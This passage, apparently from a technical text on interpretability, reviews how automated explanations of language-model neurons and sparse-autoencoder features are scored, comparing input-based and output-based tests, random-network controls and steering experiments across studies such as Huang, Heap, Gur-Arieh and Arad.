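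With equal numbers of firing and silent texts, accuracy is the average of the share of firing texts that the explanation fits and the share of silent texts that it doesn't fit. Statisticians call this *balanced accuracy*. It failed the extra-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues because it fell for only 54% of neurons in their experiments. The explanation in the first table that fits all 10 firing texts and 1,000 silent ones would have an expected accuracy of 95%, although the neuron fires on only 1% of the texts that the explanation fits.

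The gap between the sparse and dense models is too large to dismiss. Descriptions of the sparse model's neurons helped a great deal in telling texts that activate a neuron from random texts that don't, while descriptions of the dense model's neurons barely helped. But a score of 0.866 doesn't measure how often a neuron fires when its description fits a text.

### Do the explained neurons carry the concept?

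An explanation could predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the model didn't use them, so Huang and colleagues also tested the explanations with interchange interventions. They chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If a set of neurons encodes the year, replacing their activations on this prompt with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make GPT-2 XL answer "2001".

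The full experiment had two tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names. The researchers filled each task's template with at least 30 examples of the concept, checked that the model answered correctly, and made 256 random pairs of texts. They swapped the activations of a growing share of neurons, from 1% to 100%, and counted how often the model gave the other text's answer.

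Three methods were used to choose the neurons. The first used GPT-4's explanations, starting with the neurons most confidently assigned to the concept. The second chose neurons at random. The third, token-activation correlation, chose neurons that were highly active on the concept's tokens and less active on the other tokens in the test texts.

The neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random neurons on most tasks. For numbers, they did better than random neurons but far worse than neurons chosen by token-activation correlation. Swapping all the neurons changed the model's answers on every task, so a better result was possible. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect.

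This is a demanding test of a label because both texts in a pair contain an example of the concept, so a neuron passes only if its activation depends on which example is present. A neuron that fires equally strongly on every country would fit the label "locations" perfectly, but swapping its activation between "Canada" and "France" would change nothing. The model might still use that neuron to detect that the text mentions a place.

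However, this objection doesn't explain why the third method did so much better. It also selected neurons by the inputs they fire on, without looking at their effects, and those neurons together carried much of the information about which example was present. If GPT-4's explanations had correctly identified the neurons that respond to locations, they should have led to a similar set. The third method did have the advantage of using activations on the test texts themselves, whereas GPT-4 wrote the explanations from unrelated excerpts.

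According to Huang and colleagues, it would be strong evidence for an explanation if the neurons passed on a single task, while each failure only makes the explanation less credible, since it might pass on an untried task. Neurons with the same vague explanation can also serve different functions. One neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect numbers in an early layer, and another might help to compare two numbers in a later one.

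They also doubt that single neurons are the right units to explain. They found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the model's answer, and in the middle and later layers they saw effects only when they swapped neurons in several consecutive layers at once. The result is therefore poor evidence that any particular neuron does nothing. It does show that using these explanations to choose which neurons to edit would usually work no better than choosing neurons at random.

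### High scores in untrained networks

A transformer with random weights can't predict text, so it has learned no concepts for an explanation to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated scores reflect this. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

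- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, except that the token embeddings and output embeddings kept their trained values.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activate the feature, a test called fuzzing. The score was the AUC of these judgements, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

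In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because many concepts in language are rare, while a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be.

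In a further control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. This helps to explain why the random networks scored highly. They still gave a token the same embedding each time, so their features could respond consistently to particular words even though no layer had learned anything.

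One feature from the model before training fired on "trainers". Its strongest examples were about tennis coaches, devices for practising tasks, and Asics running shoes. The feature responds to the token whatever it means, like the "press" neuron of Geva and colleagues, but the explanation mentioned people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations. In a network with fully random weights, a feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the explanation described people or entities with authority over something. These features are often simpler than their explanations.

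To measure this simplicity, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If q(w) is token w's share of the feature's total activation in its trigger examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ_w q(w) log₂ q(w)

in bits. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, while the random versions generally had lower entropy and showed no such growth. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and a high score, which means that they fired on many different words and an explanation still captured the pattern. In the random networks, features that fired on many words tended to have poor scores.

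The average score hides this difference because it counts a feature for one word the same as a feature for an idea that many words can express. OpenAI's token lookup table would be a useful comparison, because an explanation can score higher than the table only by describing the context. Reporting how much higher the explanations score, for both trained and random models, would test more directly whether they describe anything learned.

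### What does a score mean if an untrained network earns it?

Random vectors served as a control for top tokens because any theme that people found in them was a coincidence. An untrained network is a different kind of control because explanations of its features can be true. If a feature fires only on "trainers", the explanation "the word 'trainers'" is a true claim about its inputs and should get a high score. The control therefore shows that such a claim can be true without any learning, not that the score is wrong.

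Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's therefore doesn't give the share of correct explanations, because the trained model may also have features for single words, and may use them. The comparison does show that a high average score isn't enough to conclude that the autoencoder has found concepts the model learned. Heap and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion, and say explicitly that autoencoders may capture much more in trained models than in random ones. They studied only one family of models and used one model to write and score the explanations, but Ye and colleagues had also found that neurons in randomly initialised versions of Gemma and Llama scored only slightly to moderately lower than those in the trained versions.

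Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder contains the direction each feature writes. The researchers trained some autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with one of these parts fixed at random values. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could change, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

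For each of 200 soft-frozen and 200 fully trained features, GPT-4o-mini used the feature's explanation to classify 50 texts on which the feature fired and 50 on which it did not. Average accuracy was 0.88 for the soft-frozen features and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the score than it sounds, because the explanations describe when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen version had a fully trained encoder. A cosine of 0.8 also leaves 36% of each direction's squared length free to change. When the researchers froze the encoder, so that training could adjust only the thresholds at which features fired, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The score therefore does fall when training can't control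 which inputs drive a feature, but it gives little evidence of whether the direction the feature writes is learned or nearly random.

The researchers also ran a causal test, swapping feature activations between two cities to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. Soft-frozen autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72, while the fully frozen versions scored roughly 0.6. But this test doesn't use explanations. It trains a mask to choose which of 73,728 features to swap, and with so many to choose from, a set of features can produce the right edit even if none of them has a meaning anyone could write down.

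## Do input-based and output-based tests agree on the same units?

To compare the two kinds of test fairly, researchers have to apply both to the same units and to descriptions written from both kinds of evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this for about 12,000 units.

### Three kinds of evidence for a description

For each unit, a language model, usually GPT-4o mini, wrote a description from one of three kinds of evidence.

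- *MaxAct* uses trigger examples, typically the five texts on which the unit's activation is highest.
- *VocabProj* uses the vocabulary projection of the unit's output vector. The explainer gets the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.
- *TokenChange* uses the running model. The researchers hold the unit's activation at a high value on 32 random snippets of text and average the change in each token's logit. The explainer gets the 20 tokens that rise most and the 20 that fall most.

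VocabProj estimates a unit's direct effect on the output, while TokenChange also includes the response of later layers. Each method takes less than 1% of the computation needed to search 25,000 texts for examples that trigger Gemma-2 2B's feed-forward features.

The units were sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, plus neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. For the neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested descriptions from the research lab Transluce. Transluce's method, which they call MaxAct++, writes several descriptions of each neuron from trigger examples and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

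### One test for each side

In the *input-based* test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The researchers record the unit's highest activation in each sentence. The description passes if these values average higher for the first five sentences than for the other five.

The *output-based* test has four steps:

1. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens while the researchers hold the unit's activation at a fixed value.
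2. They repeat this for four values, two positive and two negative, chosen to change the next-token probabilities by a set amount. This gives 12 texts.
3. They produce two more sets of 12 texts by doing the same with two other units, picked at random.
4. GPT-4o mini reads the description and all three sets, and picks the set that fits best. The description passes if this is the right one.

The input-based test is lenient because a description passes even if the unit fires on only one of the five sentences that should activate it. A description that is much too broad can therefore score well, as it can with top-and-random sampling.

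Guessing also succeeds at different rates in the two tests. A guess passes the output-based test a third of the time, but its chance of passing the input-based test depends on the unit. A neuron's activation varies from sentence to sentence, so a meaningless description will pass about half the time. A sparse-autoencoder feature may have zero activation on all ten sentences, in which case the averages are equal and the description fails. We therefore can't compare the raw pass rates of neurons and features.

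### Which descriptions passed

On the input-based test, MaxAct's descriptions of Llama's neurons passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 74% for TokenChange and 71.2% for VocabProj. MaxAct++ had the highest pass rate, at 89.8%.

On the output-based test, VocabProj and TokenChange usually beat MaxAct, though by a smaller margin. For Gemma-2's residual-stream features, MaxAct passed 49.2% of the time, VocabProj 56.5% and TokenChange 54.9%. If the judge guesses at random whenever a description doesn't help, a pass rate of p means that the description helped in (3p − 1)/2 of cases. That is 24% for MaxAct and 35% for VocabProj, so even the output-based descriptions usually failed to identify the unit's effect.

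Results for three other groups of features show that the pattern isn't uniform. Each cell gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input-based test, then the percentage that passed the output-based test. The margins of error are at most about three percentage points.

| Evidence | Llama-3.1, feed-forward | GPT-2, residual stream | GPT-2, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
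| VocabProj | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three, raw evidence together | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| All three, finished descriptions joined | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

MaxAct scores far higher than the other two methods on the input-based test in every group. On the output-based test, the three methods are indistinguishable for GPT-2's residual-stream features and close to chance for its feed-forward features. VocabProj also does worse in early layers, as expected if those layers use different coordinates from the output.

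Combining the evidence usually improved both pass rates. For GPT-2's residual-stream features, giving the explainer all three kinds of evidence raised the input-based rate from 44.4% to 60.4%, although the added evidence was about output. One reason may be that a feature's top tokens often include tokens that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions also help, by giving Gemini more chances to write a sentence containing an activating token.

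The last row supports the idea that wording matters. A joined description includes the whole MaxAct description, so it contains at least as much information about inputs. But for Llama's features it passed the input-based test 39.1% of the time, against 56.4% for MaxAct alone. Gemini probably wrote some of its five sentences about the output part of the description. Joined descriptions did best on the output-based test in most comparisons, so a description's form can raise its score on one test and lower it on the other.

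Six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features. They preferred MaxAct on inputs, VocabProj on outputs and the combination on both, though VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than expected.

### Detecting a word and writing a word

A description can fail because the explainer worded it badly. Arad and colleagues avoided this by using each feature's top tokens directly. Their *input score* is the share of a feature's activating tokens that are among its 20 top tokens. It is high in early layers and near zero in late ones. Their *output score* measures whether amplifying a feature makes the model produce that feature's top tokens.

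The researchers run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the feature's best-ranked top token in the model's next-token predictions. If its rank is r, its probability p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

P = (1 − r/V)·p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P in a normal run. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor in P is close to 1 for any token the model is likely to produce. On a neutral prompt, the score is therefore roughly the probability of the most likely of the 20 tokens when the feature is amplified.

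Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features per layer of Gemma-2, 2,600 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 4,200 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Output scores were near zero in the first half of the layers and rose in the last third. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. Only a few features scored high on both, and most scored either high on one and almost zero on the other, or low on both.

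This separation follows partly from how the two scores are defined. A feature that fires on "hair" would normally have to make the model write "hair" next to score high on both, and texts rarely repeat a word immediately.

The few features with high scores on both tests tend to have both a word and words that often appear with it among their top tokens, so a feature may detect one word and promote another. For one feature in layer 18, the top tokens are forms of "contact", with "lenses" further down. It fires on "contact", and amplifying it makes the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Another feature has "entered" at the top and makes the model write "into".

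A feature with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. The feature that fires on "primary" has an output score of 0.000005, because amplifying it almost never makes the model write "primary". But at high strength, it makes the model write "school school school", as though the model had just read "primary". The input label was correct, and it even predicts this effect if we consider what usually follows the word.

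### Choosing features for steering

Arad and colleagues next tested whether the output score identifies features that steer well. For each feature, they generated 50 short texts and counted how many of its top tokens appeared in each. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random didn't raise the average. Features in late layers averaged about 0.8, so filtering by output score does more than select late layers.

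This comparison favors the output score, because the score and the word count use the same 20 tokens. The AxBench benchmark is a better check because it pairs each feature with a concept and has a language model rate the steered text for how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and whether it follows the instructions. Using only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the combined rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

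Arad and colleagues report the gain as two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered results with the lower scores in the original AxBench study. Against their own unfiltered results, the gain is 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Removing a feature also removes its concept from the average, so part of the gain comes from excluding concepts for which the benchmark's feature is unsuitable. Simply instructing the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07.

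The results still support choosing features by their effects rather than their inputs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion across several steering methods and tasks. Researchers usually pick the features whose activations are most strongly associated with the desired behaviour, but these were not the most effective at producing it.

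### A neuron that fires on "is"

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example of a neuron with a known input label and a measured effect in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked Llama-3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions about state capitals, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

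For the Dallas question, the researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the most likely answers. This left 257 neurons. They chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group was neuron 8079 in layer 23, which Transluce describes as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

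Transluce chose this description from 20 candidates by simulation score, which supports a claim about which inputs activate the neuron. The score doesn't show that the neuron makes the model name a capital, though the description makes this plausible because a city's name often follows "is" in such sentences.

To test the neuron's causal role, Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. They measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. Changing this one activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. On the Dallas question, this would mean answering "Texas" instead of "Austin".

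This is good evidence for a causal-role claim. The factors keep the activation between zero and twice its normal value, a much smaller change than in many steering experiments. The effect is also specific, because the model answers with the intermediate step of the reasoning rather than with nonsense.

It is still unclear whether the neuron's value vector promotes the names of capitals directly or the neuron activates later neurons that do. Eight layers follow the neuron, and the researchers found neurons in the last two that help to produce "Austin". Projecting the value vector onto the vocabulary, and intervening with the later layers held fixed, would distinguish these possibilities.

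The experiment also doesn't establish how specific the neuron's role is. It may help with state capitals, with capitals in general, or with any question whose answer requires a second step. Testing it on questions about national capitals and state governors would distinguish these possibilities. The researchers chose the neuron for both its influence and its description, so the example shows that one unit can pass both an input test and a causal test, but not how often this happens. When they steered their group of neurons described as about states, the top answer did not change, although the group's estimated contribution was large.

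### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features under the same scores

When Arora and colleagues fixed all but about 200 of Llama's neurons at their average activations, the remaining neurons still reproduced the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost completely. This suggests that neurons are reasonable units of explanation. Ye and colleagues compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features using SAEBench, a collection of automatic tests.

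Their comparison included *transcoders*, which are separate networks that learn to reproduce a feed-forward block using sparsely active units. It also included a version of the feed-forward block in which they kept the ten largest activations and set all others to zero. The results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B were as follows:

| Units | Description score | Isolation | Causality | Output variance captured |
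|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.952 | 0.012 | 100% |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.943 | 0.009 | 16% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.985 | 0.002 | 70% |
| Transcoder units | 0.790 | 0.940 | 0.010 | 64% |

The description score measures how well descriptions predict firing. Ye and colleagues also used it to compare trained and random networks. The next two columns come from a test in which researchers edit a fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital. Causality is the share of edits that change the intended fact, and isolation is the share of other facts that stay the same.

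Sparse-autoencoder features had slightly higher description scores than neurons, including in Llama-3.1-8B (0.817 against 0.751). Counting only the ten most active neurons removed most of this gap, but those neurons captured just 16% of the variation in the layer's output. The neurons' score rose because this restriction discarded many weak activations, which are hard to predict from a sentence but together make up most of the layer's output.

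Causality scores were close to zero for every kind of unit. This explains much of the high isolation, because an edit that has no effect leaves all other facts unchanged. Edits through sparse-autoencoder features had the highest isolation and the lowest causality.

These results show that a set of units can have a high average description score while offering almost no control over the model's answers in this test. The low scores on the causal test don't show that the descriptions are false, because that test doesn't use them. Each edit also affected only one layer, and other layers may store the same fact, a problem Huang and colleagues also met in their interchange tests.

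Similar scores can also come from quite different units. Ye and colleagues matched each neuron's value vector with the most similar transcoder direction. The best match had a cosine below 0.3 for 41% of neurons and above 0.9 for only 5.7%. The transcoder may have split the neurons' functions into simpler parts, or it may have learned units that the original block doesn't contain, and the description score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

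### Four scores for each description

A single score can hide why a description fails. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) therefore gives each description four scores, each with a maximum of 1.

*Clarity* compares the unit's activations on texts that a language model generates from the description with its activations on ordinary texts. It equals |2A − 1|, where A is the chance that a generated text activates the unit more strongly than an ordinary one. *Responsiveness* applies the same formula to existing texts, which a language model has sorted by whether they express the description. *Purity* uses the same sorted texts and measures whether the unit's strongest activations occur only on those that express the description.

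The fourth score, which they call *faithfulness*, covers only the unit's causal role. The model continues random texts with the unit's activation at several settings. If R is the largest share of continuations that fit the description at any setting, and R₀ is the share with the unit switched off, the score is

(R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if R is below R₀. If 10% of the continuations are about drinks with the unit off and 40% at the best setting, the score is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

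The scores can distinguish between kinds of mistakes. One feature activates on "under someone's belt", and its description is "belt". Existing texts that activate the feature usually fit the description, so responsiveness and purity are high. But texts written from that description are mostly about clothing, so clarity is low.

A weakness of clarity is that its formula takes an absolute value, so units that encode a concept by firing less can also score high. Suppose the toy neuron that fires on measures is given the description "drinks", and the four tokens serve as the texts. Both drinks activate the neuron less than both measures, so A is 0 and clarity is 1. Purity is only 0.42, because the neuron fires most strongly on "kg" and "yard".

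Puri and colleagues compared three sets of descriptions for features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, from trigger examples | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Their own, from trigger examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| From the vocabulary projection | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The vocabulary projection did best on the causal score and worst on clarity, which agrees with the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Better use of trigger examples improved the first three scores but not the fourth. Giving the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 but left faithfulness almost unchanged, at 0.17 and 0.16. A better description of a unit's inputs therefore doesn't necessarily describe its effect better.

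Puri and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested Transluce's descriptions for a layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which come from the same collection as the state-capital neuron's description. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity.

Gemma-2's neurons had an average faithfulness of only 0.01, but this is not a fair comparison with the features. The researchers steered each feature starting from its highest activation in the dataset, whereas they steered each neuron by multiplying the activation it already had. A neuron that is barely active on a random text will stay barely active after this multiplication, even if it has a strong effect when it fires.

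*Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-form sentences with descriptions in a structured language, has since adopted all four scores.

### Units that steer a concept they never detect

Input-based and output-based tests can also disagree when a model represents two concepts along the same direction, which it can do if the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose that texts about tea add (1, 0) to the residual stream and texts about skiing add (−1, 0). A sparse-autoencoder feature whose key and output vector are both (1, 0) activates on tea and has zero activation on skiing.

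This feature matches skiing perfectly if we compare directions and ignore their signs. Ablating it on a text about skiing does nothing, because its activation is already zero. But setting its activation to −1 adds (−1, 0) to the stream and pushes the model towards skiing. The feature therefore fails the input-based test for "skiing" but passes a steering test.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found five such pairs in a toy model that compressed 32 known concepts into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. For each of the 22, a well-trained sparse autoencoder had a feature whose direction closely matched the concept's, but for two concepts that feature never fired when the concept was present. In a badly trained autoencoder, this happened for 17 of the 22. Some of the silent features matched their concept's direction almost perfectly, with a cosine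 above 0.99.

Researchers can check every concept in the toy model, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in language models. In GPT-2 small, Bal found matching features for only seven of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inactive when its concept appeared. One case is too few to estimate a rate. The mechanism is still a reason to report the sign of a steering intervention, since an effect that appears only at −1 is not one the feature has in normal use.

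### Wrong description or two roles?

When a unit's input and output descriptions disagree, one of them may be false, or the unit may detect one thing and output another. We can find out which by testing the input description against the unit's inputs and the output description against its outputs.

Many descriptions fail even the test that matches their type. For Gemma-2's residual-stream features, MaxAct descriptions passed the input-based test about 57% of the time, and VocabProj descriptions identified the right output in about 35% of cases after correcting for guesses. Both descriptions can therefore have passed their matching tests for at most about 35% of the features. For the rest, we can't conclude that the unit has two roles. Some failures on the output-based test will be due to the test itself, because the judge may miss a subtle effect or the chosen activation may be too weak to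 produce one.

Input and output descriptions of the same feature can both pass their tests and still differ, but they are usually related. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct (input) and VocabProj (output) descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features, using only descriptions that had passed their tests. They judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23%, the two differed but made sense together, as with a feature that activates on political events and promotes units of time such as days and weeks. The remaining 13% had no clear relationship.

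So when both descriptions have some support, they often differ because they describe different roles of the same feature. The unrelated 13% are harder to interpret. They may include both features whose two roles are connected within the model but look unrelated to people, and descriptions that passed by luck, since a guess passes the output-based test a third of the time.

Output evidence can also help find inputs that activate a feature but don't appear among its top examples. Neuronpedia lists some features as dead because they never activated on its texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of these from Gemma-2 and built prompts from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had found. At least one prompt activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the feed-forward ones. In 73% of the successful cases, the beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough.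 The researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so these results need to be compared with the success rate for random tokens. If random tokens succeed much less often, these features do have related inputs and outputs, and the label "dead" reflected the choice of texts.

The output-based test could also make a unit's input and output roles look more separate than they are, because it amplifies the unit on prompts such as "I think", where the unit may never fire. In an article about tariffs, the feature that activates on business competition and promotes war-related words would ideally make the model write "trade war", but on a neutral prompt it may just make the model write about soldiers. Changing the activation on examples that trigger the unit would test both halves of the description together. Arora and colleagues did this with the state-capital neuron by varying its activation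 on questions about state capitals.
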